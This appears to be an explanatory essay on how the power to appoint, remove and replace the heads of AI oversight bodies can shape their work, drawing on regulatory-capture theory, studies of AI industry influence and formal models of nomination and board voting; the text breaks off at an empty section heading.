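# Appointment Chokepoints and Regulatory Capture in AI Oversight

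## What it means to control an oversight body through its head

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the US Commerce Department unit that tests the most capable AI models, lost two directors between April and July 2026. In November it still had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

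Whoever chooses the head of an oversight body, dismisses that person or leaves the post empty can change what the body does without a new law or any change to its legal duties. Lawyers and political scientists have long studied this kind of control in fields such as nuclear safety and environmental protection. The same questions now arise for the organisations that check AI models, many of which are only a few years old.

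### Oversight bodies and their work

An oversight body is any public or private body that tests, audits, investigates or regulates AI developers or AI systems. The main kinds differ a good deal in what they can make a company do:

- Government testing institutes, such as CAISSI and the UK's AI Security Institute, measure what a model can do and what harm it might cause, usually with the developer's consent.
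- Regulators with legal powers over AI, such as the European Commission's AI Office, can demand information from a developer and start a process that ends in a fine.
- General regulators, such as competition and data protection authorities, apply laws to AI companies that they also apply to everyone else.
- Private auditors and evaluation firms examine a model or a company's safety practices by arrangement with the company.
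- Company boards choose and dismiss the executives who decide whether to release a model.

These bodies test, set rules, investigate and publish, though few do all four. CAISSI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), mostly tests. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* says the centre makes voluntary agreements with developers, runs unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and helps industry write voluntary standards. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* records that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have signed such agreements.

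Under the same job description, the centre is also industry's main contact point in government and is supposed to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. The choice of director matters partly because a director could spend most of the centre's time on dangerous capabilities, or most of it on promoting American products, and stay within the mandate either way.

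### What the head can start, stop or delay

Feinstein and Nou's *Strategic Subdelegation* describes the classic account of bureaucracy, in which Congress gives agency heads vast authority to make decisions. How much of that authority a head can use alone depends on the task.

A head has the most discretion over publishing. Unless a statute requires a report, the head can withhold a finished one without giving a reason. In August 2026, members of Congress began asking why CAISSI had stopped releasing its findings, but the Associated Press does not identify who made that decision, so the halt is not evidence against any particular director.

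The head of an oversight body picks which models to test and which dangers to look for, and can call off a test. Starting a test is harder where participation is voluntary, because the developer has to agree. A single head can usually open or drop an investigation, while on a commission the members vote. There may be no public record of a dropped case.

Binding rules are the slowest to change. To make or repeal one, a US federal agency must normally publish a proposal, take comments and give reasons that a court can review. A new head therefore can't repeal a rule quickly, but can delay a draft rule for years.

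Stopping or delaying an agency's work tends to be easier than starting it, and a shortage of staff widens the gap. Bednar (2025) argues that insufficient capacity keeps presidents from carrying out their policies, drawing on a survey of federal executives, more than 115 million personnel records and over 5,000 rulemakings from three presidencies. That argument concerns presidents who want agencies to act, but a head who wants an agency to do less runs into the problem less often, except where doing less means repealing a rule. CAISSI has $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. With that budget, a director would soon run out of staff when trying to test every new model thoroughly, but not when testing very few.

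The head may also fail to control the staff, or choose not to. Gailmard (2023) argues that political appointees depend on the president's support to keep their posts, and that they may cede control to career officials in trying to build a good reputation with the president. The head of a body is therefore in a strong position to steer it, but the staff may not follow.

### The five steps of an appointment

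Under the US Constitution, the president nominates senior officers and appoints them with the Senate's consent. Congress may give the power to appoint "inferior officers" to the president alone, the courts or the heads of departments (Justia, *Stages of Appointment Process*). *Appointment and Confirmation of Executive Branch Leadership* (Congressional Research Service, 2015) divides the process for posts that need Senate approval into three stages: selection and nomination, Senate consideration, and appointment.

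Those stages end when the official takes office, but control over the official continues. The same report also covers fixed terms, limits on removal and ways to fill a post temporarily. The full cycle of a post can be divided into five steps.

| Step | What it settles | Who may hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Nomination | Which candidates come up at all | A president, minister, department head, board committee or trade association |
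| Approval | Whether the candidate takes office | A legislature, a cabinet or shareholders; for many posts, nobody but the nominator |
| Tenure | How long the official may stay, and whether they may stay on after the term ends | Whoever writes the statute, charter or contract |
| Removal | Who may dismiss the official, and for what reasons | A president, minister or board, sometimes subject to review by a court |
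| Replacement | Who runs the body while the post is empty | Whoever may name a temporary head, or a rule that promotes the deputy |

A body's appointing authority is the person or group with the power to choose its head or members. Sometimes one person holds this power, and sometimes several institutions share it.

Legislatures can add or leave out steps in the appointment process. Senate approval is the default for US officers, but not all of them need it, as Stiff explained in testimony for the Congressional Research Service. In its defence authorisation act for 2022, Congress extended the requirement to special envoys and similar diplomatic posts with significant authority, whatever their title. Heston argues in the *NYU Annual Survey of American Law* that confirmation has become the main restraint on a president's ability to direct independent agencies, and that presidents influence those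 agencies despite laws that restrict dismissal.

The two basic removal rules are at-will removal, which requires no stated reason, and for-cause protection, which allows removal only for listed reasons, such as neglect of duty or malfeasance. Without for-cause protection, an official's superior can end a five-year term early whenever they choose.

The case of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend US networks, shows how the steps interact. Its last Senate-confirmed director left in January 2025, according to ExecutiveGov's *Palantir CISO Michael LoSapio Nominated to Lead CISA*. President Trump's first nominee waited more than a year for confirmation and withdrew in April 2026. In the meantime, the agency was led by two acting heads in turn, who served temporarily without going through the normal appointment procedure. The first lost the role when the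 Department of Homeland Security reassigned him. In late 2026 Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, the chief information security officer of the data analytics company Palantir. According to TechCentral.ie's *Palantir CISO chosen to lead US cyber security effort*, some experts think the second acting head, Nick Andersen, could end up leading the agency for the rest of Trump's term. If he did, the confirmation process would have stopped one nominee without giving the Senate any say over who ran the agency.

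### Where a step becomes a chokepoint

An appointment chokepoint is a point in the selection, removal or replacement of a body's leaders where one actor can decide how the body behaves. The phrase is descriptive rather than an established term. Researchers write instead about appointment power, removal power and the politics of vacancies.

Controlling a step in the appointment process doesn't always mean controlling a chokepoint. The Senate can reject a nominee to head CISA but can't nominate its own, so it can only block. Whether blocking achieves anything depends on the reversion outcome, meaning what happens to the post if a nominee fails or nobody is nominated. If an acting head whom the president likes stays in charge, the president loses little from a refusal. *Control without Confirmation* (Kinane 2021), which uses an original dataset of vacancies across 15 executive departments from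 1977 to 2016, reports that presidents frequently fill posts with unconfirmed temporary officials or leave them empty.

For a body run by a board, the reversion outcome can be paralysis. A board needs a quorum, the minimum number of members required to take decisions, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission lost its quorum in 1977. Its general counsel at the time recalled on the legal blog Take Care (2017) that it could not act as a commission from 1 July until October. The delay in filling a seat had the same effect as an order to stop. Such a delay need not be deliberate. The commission's staff had repeatedly warned the new Carter administration, and Benn (2024) points out that the Senate has been taking longer over nominees for decades.

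Unlike the head of a Senate-confirmed agency, the director of CAISI takes office without a Senate vote. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* reports that Fall, the center's second director of 2026, arrived a week after news broke of his predecessor's exit. The administration picks the director, can force the director out and names the acting head, so it controls every step that could be a chokepoint.

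### Three kinds of control

The same steps can serve very different controllers, and it matters which one is using them.

Sometimes the regulated industry controls appointments to the body that oversees it. In North Carolina, licensed dentists elected the practising dentists who made up most of the state's dental board, and the board told non-dentists to stop selling teeth whitening. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the board could not claim the state's immunity from competition law, because practising dentists controlled it and the state did not actively supervise it. Dentists did not have to bribe or persuade the regulators, because they elected most of them. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry, through its own actions, directs regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's interest.

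Elected officials and the people who work for them can also control the steps, and this political control may or may not serve the regulated industry. In the spring of 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials, science adviser Michael Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, to help manage CAISSI. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House to report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed reporting by the news site The Information.

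A third possibility is another arm of the state with its own interests, such as a military or an intelligence service. Military officials want to use AI as well as keep it safe. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) quotes the leader of the Pentagon's AI office, who gives its mission as ensuring "decisive military superiority across every domain". In October 2026 Trump put the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy, and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, also joined it. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that these choices frame model safety as a national security matter needing executive discretion and secrecy. The choices give security officials a say over AI policy, but they do not establish that those officials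 control CAISSI, whose three transferred staff are to report to Kratsios and Cairncross.

### Accountability to one observer, capture to another

Collin Burns was CAISSI's director for four days in April 2026. The White House had him removed after realising that he used to work for Anthropic, one of the companies whose models the centre evaluates, according to a Washington Post report that MeriTalk cites. SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* recounts that the Pentagon had effectively blacklisted Anthropic in February, after the company refused to loosen safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Observers who agree on these facts can still interpret the removal differently. One may see a sensible guard against capture, because a company's former employee should not be grading that company and its rivals. Another may see an administration punishing a company it was fighting with.

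Observers disagree about whether an appointment amounts to capture partly because it comes before the conduct that would settle the question. To call it capture, an observer needs evidence that the industry brought about the appointment and that the body then served the industry at the public's expense. A candidate's employment history proves neither. LoSapio's years at Palantir could bring CISA technical skill or leniency toward contractors, and nobody can tell which from his CV.

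The disagreement is also about whom an agency should answer to. In much of American legal thought, accountability means answering to elected officials. The Yale Law Journal article *Agency Design and Political Control* describes the canonical view that the legislature and the executive can keep an agency responsive and accountable by carefully choosing its structure and procedures. Neomi Rao, a legal scholar who later became a federal judge, goes further. In a passage reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Arguments in favor of strong executive appointment and removal power*, she reads the Supreme Court's decision in *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB*, a case about the board that oversees company auditors, as treating removal as the constitutionally required means of presidential oversight. On this view, a president who replaces a regulator is doing what voters elected him to do.

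The dissent in that case argued nearly the opposite. In Rao's summary, in Ballotpedia's *Arguments against strong executive appointment and removal power*, statutes protect the heads of independent agencies specifically to limit the president's political control. Others add that protection from dismissal lets officials build expertise and attracts better people to these posts. On this view, an expert's independence from the White House is itself a public good, and an appointment that reduces that independence is a loss even if no company gains from it.

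The argument over CAISSI's new reporting line follows the same split. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leadership needed to be closer to where decisions on AI are made. Some outsiders told the Associated Press that the closeness could bring prominence and perhaps money to the centre, which has only $10 million a year. Critics fear that officials might alter or mute its findings in deference to the technology industry. If that happened, the industry would have got its way through political control, and anyone looking only at who signed the appointment would miss it.

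## How regulated industries come to control their regulators

Theories of regulatory capture grew out of arguments about the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), which Congress created in 1887 to regulate the railways. Farmers and merchants had demanded federal control because they thought the railways overcharged them. By the 1950s a number of scholars believed that the commission mainly protected the railways, and they wanted to know how this had happened. Later writers looked for causes that would apply to any industry. Their answers are relevant to appointments because they suggest different reasons why an industry would care who runs an agency.

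### Agencies that lose their supporters

The political scientist Samuel Huntington argued in *The Marasmus of the ICC* (1952) that an agency needs political allies to survive. The Interstate Commerce Commission's early allies were the people who had campaigned for it. As their interest faded, the commission came to rely on the railways to defend it in Washington. In Huntington's account, it made decisions in return that favoured railways over competitors such as trucking firms.

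Marver Bernstein generalized this into a life cycle in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955). Public anger at some abuse produces a law. The young agency is keen but inexperienced, and the industry fights it hard. After a while the public and Congress stop paying attention, and only the regulated firms still deal with the agency every day. The agency learns to avoid conflict with them and eventually, even without bribery, mostly protects the way they already do business. Appointments could speed this up, since a president filling a seat that the public has forgotten will mostly hear from the industry about whom to choose.

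Proponents of this view often cite an 1892 letter by Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon afterwards became attorney general. Olney advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the act that created the commission. He predicted that the commission would increasingly see things the railways' way as it got older, and would become "a sort of barrier between the railroad corporations and the people". Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, point out that the letter inspired both Huntington and Bernstein but shows only what one interested observer expected. It is not direct evidence of what the commission later did.

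The historian Gabriel Kolko rejected the ageing story. In *Railroads and Regulation* (1965) he argued that the railways had wanted federal regulation from the start. Their private agreements to keep rates up repeatedly collapsed because members cheated, and a federal commission could hold rates steady and protect the railways from hostile state legislatures. Olney's letter is a problem for Kolko's argument too, since Olney apparently had to talk at least one railway president out of seeking repeal.

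The dispute matters for AI because most of the bodies that oversee it are young. If Bernstein was right, they have some years before capture becomes a serious danger, but if Kolko was right, the industry may already have influenced their founding statutes and the choice of their first leaders.

### Concentrated gains and diffuse costs

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler offered a reason why industries in general would win these contests. He treated regulation as something valuable that politicians can trade for votes and money. The state can subsidise an industry, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products or fix prices.

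Suppose a rule moves $100 million a year from 50 million customers to five firms. Each customer loses $2, too little to justify the effort of finding out about the rule, let alone campaigning against it. Each firm gains $20 million, which gives it a strong reason to organise. Stigler concluded that regulation is generally "acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit". His examples were limits on the weight of trucks and the licensing of occupations. As Carpenter and Moss note, these came mostly from state legislatures and not from agencies, so they provide little direct evidence of who controls an agency's head.

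Stigler's argument also seems to prove too much. If small, well-organised groups always beat large ones, it is hard to see why regulated firms so often lose. Sam Peltzman took up the problem in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976). He imagined a regulator who sets a price *p* so as to get as much political support as possible. Support *M* rises with the industry's profit *π* and falls as the price goes up, because customers object. The regulator's best price is the one at which

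(∂M/∂π) × (dπ/dp) = −∂M/∂p

The left side is the support that a slightly higher price would win from the industry, and the right side is the support it would lose among customers. At the price a monopolist would choose, profit is at its peak, so dπ/dp and the left side are both zero. Customers still object to that price, so the regulator gains support by lowering it. Capture in this model is therefore usually partial, and the industry does better than it would under competition but not as well as it wants.

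The same reasoning applies when a president or minister chooses the head of an agency. Choosing someone friendlier to the industry wins more of its support, but past some point voters notice, and the politician loses more support from them than the industry adds. The industry has more influence over appointments to obscure posts than to prominent ones because voters are less likely to notice the obscure ones.

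Stigler and his contemporaries mostly worried about rules that shut out competitors. Carpenter and Moss think the more common worry in recent decades has been corrosive capture, in which firms get rules weakened or get an agency to stop enforcing them. AI companies could plausibly want either. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes technology companies promoting standards that mirror their own internal practices, knowing that rivals with fewer resources will struggle to comply. It also gives reasons to expect capture in AI, including the speed of innovation and how much more the companies know than their regulators.

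### Agencies that can hide what they find

Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole built their theory around that gap in knowledge. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991) treats the agency and Congress as separate players, with the agency working for Congress but knowing more than it does.

In their model, a firm knows whether its costs are low or high, but Congress doesn't. Congress has to let a high-cost firm earn enough to survive, so a low-cost firm that passes for a high-cost one keeps the difference as profit. Congress sets up an agency to investigate, which sometimes finds proof that costs are low and sometimes finds nothing. The agency can't forge proof, but it can claim to have found none, and a low-cost firm will pay it to hide what it found.

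How much a firm will pay its regulator to conceal information depends on what the concealment is worth and how hard it is to reward officials discreetly. If concealment is worth $50 million to the firm, and each $1 of benefit to officials costs it $1.25 because it has to disguise the reward, it can offer them at most $40 million in benefits. Congress can make honest reporting worth at least that much to the agency. It can also make concealment less valuable by letting the firm keep less of what it saves when it cuts costs. Laffont and Tirole found that Congress would accept this even though it weakens the firm's incentive to be efficient.

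Carpenter and Moss object that Laffont and Tirole's book on regulation, which develops the theory further, contains no empirical test, and that models of this kind apply poorly to the capture that matters most for policy. The objection is fair for utility prices, but the basic set-up fits an AI testing institute rather well, because such an institute mainly produces findings. Outsiders who hear nothing can't tell whether the testers found nothing or withheld something. If the head decides what to publish, a company with a dangerous model only needs the head to withhold the findings.

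### Regulators who share the industry's outlook

Officials may also serve an industry's interests without knowing it, a process the legal scholar James Kwak called cultural capture in a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book. The economic theories all assume that officials know whose interests they are serving. Regulators are more likely to adopt the views of people in their social networks and people they see as part of their own group or as having higher status. An official who spends years in meetings with an industry's experts may come to see its problems as they do and find other approaches hard to imagine.

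Carpenter and Moss expect cultural capture to weaken rules more often than it creates barriers to competitors, because every firm can support a call for less regulation, whereas a barrier helps some firms and hurts others. They also think cultural capture is hard to prove. An official may agree with an industry because the industry is right, or because the intellectual climate has changed for reasons unrelated to lobbying. They would call it capture only if firms had deliberately shaped opinion for their own benefit and the public was worse off as a result.

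An appointment can achieve the same result much faster, because the appointing authority can choose someone who already holds the industry's view instead of waiting years for a regulator to absorb it. The appointee may be sincere, and nobody has to offer them anything after they take office. But technical agencies also need people who understand the industry, and many of those people learned about it by working there.

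### What it takes to prove capture

By the time Carpenter and Moss wrote, people had blamed capture for the financial crisis and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, often on thin evidence. *Corralling Capture* (Engstrom, 2013) calls capture a "much-abused" idea.

Carpenter and Moss propose a three-part standard for proving capture. Anyone alleging it should define the public interest in a way that critics could show to be wrong, and show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's. They should also show that the industry deliberately sought this shift and was effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. Showing that a firm had a motive or benefited from the policy isn't enough.

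Carpenter and Moss think scholars have often skipped the last part. The economist W. Kip Viscusi noticed that large firms stopped asking for changes to a US limit on cotton dust once they had complied with it. He inferred that they liked the cost it imposed on newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that the rule may have lasted because the public supported it, or because American institutions make rules hard to change. They also quote the economist Roger Noll's warning that every regulation redistributes income, so a search for winners will always find some. Even for their best American case, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated the airlines until its abolition, they say proof that the airlines caused its policies "remains elusive".

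New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* describes this definition as "exceptionally demanding", largely because the public interest is so hard to identify. Carpenter and Moss accept that they may miss some real cases, but argue that false alarms are currently the bigger problem. This strict standard seems right for scholars judging an agency's record. It's less helpful to a legislature designing a new agency, which has no record to judge. The legislature doesn't need to prove capture before adding safeguards against it.

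Carpenter and Moss also complain that people who find capture tend to recommend abolishing the regulation. Under what they call weak capture, industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation, but the public is still better off than with none. Only strong capture, where the public would do better with no regulation or a completely new regime, justifies scrapping it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists capture among its reasons for opposing a central government regulator for AI, and adds that the process "need not be a corrupt one". Given Carpenter and Moss's distinction, that argument is incomplete. The risk of capture counts decisively against a regulator only if the capture would probably be strong and the private alternative would be harder to capture.

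### Why an appointment attracts influence

An industry might care more about one appointment than about any single decision. As an invented example, suppose an agency will make 20 decisions that matter to the industry during its head's term. Swaying each one costs $3 million in lobbying, studies and lawyers, or $60 million in all. Influencing the choice of the head costs $10 million, a sixth as much.

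The calculation assumes that the new head will always side with the industry, which isn't guaranteed. At $3 million per decision, $10 million would pay for lobbying on just over three decisions. Influencing the appointment is therefore a better use of the money only if the appointee changes at least four decisions that would otherwise have gone against the industry. If the attempt to influence the appointment has only an even chance of working, the appointee has to change at least seven. The calculation also ignores the chance that lobbying on a single decision will fail.

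Exposure can do more damage when a company has influenced an appointment. If a company lobbies on twenty separate decisions, failing on one usually doesn't affect the others, but a scandal over an appointment can force the official out and put every later decision under suspicion. A company might reasonably spend more on lobbying to avoid that risk.

A competing firm, a trade union or a consumer group can also back a different candidate. If two sides spend $10 million each and cancel each other out, neither gains anything. And if control of the post is worth $60 million, both have reason to spend more than $10 million.

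The calculation also depends on who is paying. A firm that cares about only three of the 20 decisions can spend $9 million fighting for those and ignore the appointment. The appointment is worth most to firms with constant business before the agency, or to a trade association acting for all of them. There are few frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, and by Stigler's reasoning this should make it easy for them to organise. But they also compete fiercely, and an agency head who suits one may not suit the others.

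### What researchers have found in AI policy

Research on capture in AI has concentrated on how companies influence policy. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with experts from government, universities, think tanks and other organisations. Most worked in the United States, and the researchers did not contact anyone then affiliated with a developer of general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed the experts a table of ways an industry can influence policy, then asked which mattered most in AI and whether any were missing.

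| Channel | How it works | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Companies steer which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Companies lobby officials, in public or in private meetings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Companies influence researchers, who then influence officials | 10 |
| Information management | Companies withhold information or choose what officials see | 9 |
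| Status | Officials defer to people they regard as expert or important | 7 |
| Media capture | Companies influence press coverage | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Companies give money or favours to politicians and their staff | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Companies use procedure to delay officials | 1 |
| Information overload | Companies send officials more material than they can assess | 1 |
| Private threats | Companies threaten lawsuits or other harm | 0 |
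| Revolving door, group identity, relationship networks, capture of private regulators, public relations | Companies influence officials through jobs, shared loyalties, personal contacts, private overseers or public opinion | Between 3 and 6 each |

The counts record how many interviews identified a channel as important, not how often companies used it or whether it worked. The sample was also small and not random. Interviews are still especially useful here because much of this influence happens in private. One expert described dinners at which hosts stretched the limits on gifts as far as they could.

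Most of the experts did not think industry had captured US policy on general-purpose AI. They feared weak rules, or none, more than rules that would shut out competitors. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and one of those dismissed the idea because developers had yet to commercialise their products successfully, which is no longer true. The experts also named 14 goals for AI regulation. Nearly all wanted it to prevent harm, but their other goals varied, which makes it hard to meet Carpenter and Moss's demand for a defined public interest.

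The 15 channels do not include the choice of an agency's head. The closest is the revolving door, the movement of people between a regulator and the firms it regulates. Wei and colleagues define it to include company employees who go to work for government. The experts disagreed about it. Some thought it wasn't a major issue at the time, while another compared AI to nuclear energy in the 1950s, because there were few credible leaders on AI policy without ties to the industry. One pointed out that companies can fund government posts that have no public funding. None suggested that companies were trying to achieve capture through the structure of the agencies, but there was little to capture in early 2024, because the United States, Britain and the EU were not yet enforcing any rules specifically for general-purpose AI.

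Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, used news reports instead of interviews. They drew up a list of 27 mechanisms of capture from earlier research, civil society reports and news coverage, and refined it while labelling 100 articles. Twenty-five of the articles came from a collection the researchers had shared among themselves, and 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 instances of the mechanisms, most commonly attempts to shape public debate and cases of companies breaking or stretching existing law.

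News reports offer a broader and more recent record than 17 conversations, and other researchers can check them. But they contain only what journalists found out and thought worth printing. Labelling the mechanisms in each article also took a good deal of judgement. Two researchers read each article separately. Before they compared notes, they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They settled the differences by discussion and dropped the labels they couldn't agree on.

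Not all of the 249 instances are cases of capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense. For instance, a company that ignores copyright law may not have influenced any regulator. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how far capture occurs or determine what causes it.

Their study counted ten cases of the revolving door, six in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. It was much rarer in the Reuters reports (5 per cent) than in the researchers' own collection (24 per cent), so the total depends heavily on how they chose the articles. Their definition covers both officials who leave for a company and company people who take public office, and the total doesn't separate the two. In four of the ten cases, officials owned a stake in a company while they held public office. That is a conflict of interest regardless of who appointed them, but the count doesn't record whether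 any company had pushed for their appointment.

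## Nomination: how the power to propose a candidate shapes the regulator

A company or a president who wants a particular person in charge of a regulator needs somebody to propose that person, and often somebody else then has to approve the choice. In the standard models of appointments, the proposer has an advantage even though the approver decides last. The size of that advantage depends on what happens to the post if the approver rejects the candidate.

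### Take it or leave it

The reasoning comes from a study of local budgets. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, imagined an official, such as a school superintendent, who wants to spend as much as possible but needs voters to approve the budget. Only the official can propose a figure. If voters reject it, the budget is set at a level prescribed by law. If that level would leave schools with no money, many voters will accept a budget much larger than they would like.

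Most voters may be better off when the official can raise some tax without asking them, because the schools would then stay open after a "no" vote and the official could no longer threaten closure.

When a president nominates an agency head, the president has the superintendent's role and the Senate has the voters'. In a simple example, candidates are placed on a scale from 0 (a very lax regulator) to 10 (a very strict one). The president wants a head at 2, the Senate wants one at 6, and each prefers candidates closer to its own ideal.

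Suppose a refusal would leave the post with someone at 9, three steps from the approver's ideal of 6. The approver then accepts anyone from 3 to 9, and the proposer picks 3. If a refusal would instead leave someone at 5, the approver accepts only candidates from 5 to 7, and the proposer must settle for 5.

In general, with the approver's ideal at *a* and the reversion outcome at *q*, the approver accepts a candidate *n* when

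|*n* − *a*| ≤ |*q* − *a*|

and the proposer chooses the acceptable candidate nearest to its own ideal. With the proposer at 2 and the approver at 6, this gives:

| Reversion outcome | Candidates the approver accepts | Head the proposer gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 10 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 to 9 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 to 7 | 5 |
| 6 | Only 6 | 6 |
| 7 | 5 to 7 | 5 |
| 9 | 3 to 9 | 3 |
| 10 | 2 to 10 | 2 |

The approver does best when rejecting a candidate would lead to exactly the outcome it wants, and it loses influence as that fallback becomes stricter or laxer. A much too strict fallback helps a proposer who wants lax regulation just as much as a much too lax fallback does. The need for approval therefore constrains the proposer only when the approver would be better off rejecting the candidate.

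In Romer and Rosenthal's model, the law sets the fallback, and the official can't change it. Their example was Oregon, where each school district's fallback budget grew by a fixed formula from a base tied to its spending in 1916. Presidents, by contrast, can often choose the fallback by naming an acting head who suits them.

The model simplifies politics by assuming a single vote and a proposer who knows exactly what the approver will accept. Rosenthal himself wrote in *The Setter Model* (2012) that it puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics. Allowing more than one vote can make the proposer even stronger. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) model a proposer who makes a series of offers to a legislature, each starting from whatever the earlier votes settled. The proposer gets its favourite outcome whatever the original fallback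 was.

That result requires a rich set of possible policies, such as the many ways to divide a sum of money. It wouldn't hold for a single post with a single approver and candidates who differ only in how strict they are, because the approver could keep refusing candidates and be no worse off than under the reversion outcome.

### Officials who need no instructions

Choosing a person is useful to the proposer only if that person then makes the policy the proposer wants. *A Theory of Political Control and Agency Discretion* (Calvert, McCubbins and Weingast, 1989) models policymaking as a game among legislators, the chief executive and bureaucrats. In the simplest version, only the bureaucrats actively make policy, but the elected officials' preferences entirely determine it. The paper distinguishes an agency's authority, its power to act, from its discretion, its room to depart from those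 officials' wishes, because an agency can have plenty of authority and no discretion.

The power to propose a candidate makes a regulator's independence hard to judge from outside. If nobody gives the director of an AI testing institute an order, the director may be independent, or the appointing authority may have picked someone who already agreed with it.

Guy Farmer, a chairman of the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which decides disputes between American employers and unions, called the board a "political animal". In the same remarks, which Ronald Turner quotes in a law article, Farmer said the White House didn't tell members how to decide specific cases, but that an appointee felt pressure to carry out the philosophy the administration seemed to want.

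Choosing a head at 2 on the line doesn't guarantee a policy at 2. The appointee may cede control to career staff. Gailmard also describes the opposite problem, in which appointees with authority over policy leave the staff out and the policy lacks their expertise.

### Why a board is harder to move

On a board that decides by majority vote, the member in the middle usually determines the result. If five members hold positions at 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 on a scale, the board will usually settle on 5, because a majority would choose it over any lower or higher position.

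Suppose the member at 9 leaves, and a proposer who needs nobody's approval appoints someone at 2. The board becomes 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7, and its median moves to 3. With a single head, the same appointment would have moved the whole agency to 2. A more extreme appointee, even one at 0, would still put the board's median at 3. The proposer needs a second vacancy on the strict side to move the median to 2.

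Which seat falls vacant also matters. If the member at 1 leaves and the proposer appoints someone at 2, the median is still 5. Good Authority's *If Obama appoints Scalia's successor, the Supreme Court will really jump leftward* gives the example of President Obama's appointments of Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan to the US Supreme Court, which replaced liberal justices with other liberals and left Anthony Kennedy as the median.

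An approver at 6 constrains the proposer. When the member at 9 leaves, any candidate below 5 would move the median further from 6. If policy stays at the old median after a refusal, the approver rejects all such candidates and the proposer can do no better than 5.

In their 1999 model of Supreme Court nominations, the political scientists Bryon Moraski and Charles Shipan assumed instead that the fallback after a refusal is the median of the remaining members. With members at 1, 3, 5 and 7, the median is 4, halfway between 3 and 5, so the approver would accept a candidate at 4. On that assumption, losing a strict member helps the lax proposer before anyone has nominated a successor.

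Boards may also make policy steadier. In *Appointing the Median Voter of a Policy Board*, Waller (1998)Modeled an independent policy board and found that it greatly reduced uncertainty about policy, even though partisans chose its members for their own ends. If a board ran an AI regulator, companies could plan around rules that were less likely to swing after each election. But a board also limits the effect of each new appointment, good or bad, so an agency that industry already influences would be slow to recover.

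### How well the models fit

Two tests of this reasoning had very different results. Snyder and Weingast (2000), in *The American System of Shared Powers*, examined every appointment to the NLRB from 1949 to 1988. In their model, the president and Senate first bargain over a target policy, then try to reach it by choosing the board's median member. They can do so only when a term ends or someone resigns, so the model predicts which appointments will change policy. Snyder and Weingast report that the results fit the model "remarkably well".

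In *Are Supreme Court Nominations a Move-the-Median Game?*, Cameron and Kastellec (2016) studied all 46 Supreme Court nominations from 1937 to 2010. They placed presidents, senators, justices and nominees on a common ideological scale, then compared what happened with the predictions of several models, because it isn't obvious what senators care about. Some models, including Moraski and Shipan's, assume senators care only about where the court's median would end up. Others assume they care about the nominee's own views, since a justice who isn't the median today may become the median later.

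No version of the model fit the evidence well. Presidents often nominated people much more extreme than the model predicted the Senate would accept, and the Senate usually confirmed them. Moraski and Shipan had found support for their own predictions, but Cameron and Kastellec point out that the earlier study tested only one version of the model and used measures that are now outdated.

The difference between the NLRB and the court may come from how they were modeled. Snyder and Weingast assume that the president and Senate bargain, which gives the Senate more influence than a take-it-or-leave-it offer would. Cameron and Kastellec note that the earlier work didn't fully derive its predictions from a formal game. Or the difference may come from the institutions themselves, since NLRB members serve short terms and both employers and unions watch each seat closely.

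Neither body is much like an AI testing institute with a single director. Still, senators deferred more than the theory predicted on Supreme Court nominations, which are among the most closely watched in the country, so it would be surprising if they resisted more on nominations to obscure technical posts.

Cameron and Kastellec mention two refinements that could matter for AI. Jo, Primo and Sekiya allow for the next president to fill the seat if the Senate rejects a nominee. A Senate that expects a friendlier president soon has more reason to wait, so the current one may have to compromise. Bailey and Spitzer assume that nobody knows for certain how a nominee will behave, which gives presidents filling a court seat a reason to choose someone very extreme, to lower the risk of moving the median the wrong way. That uncertainty is larger than usual for an AI board because many potential members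 have never regulated anything.

### Who is available to choose

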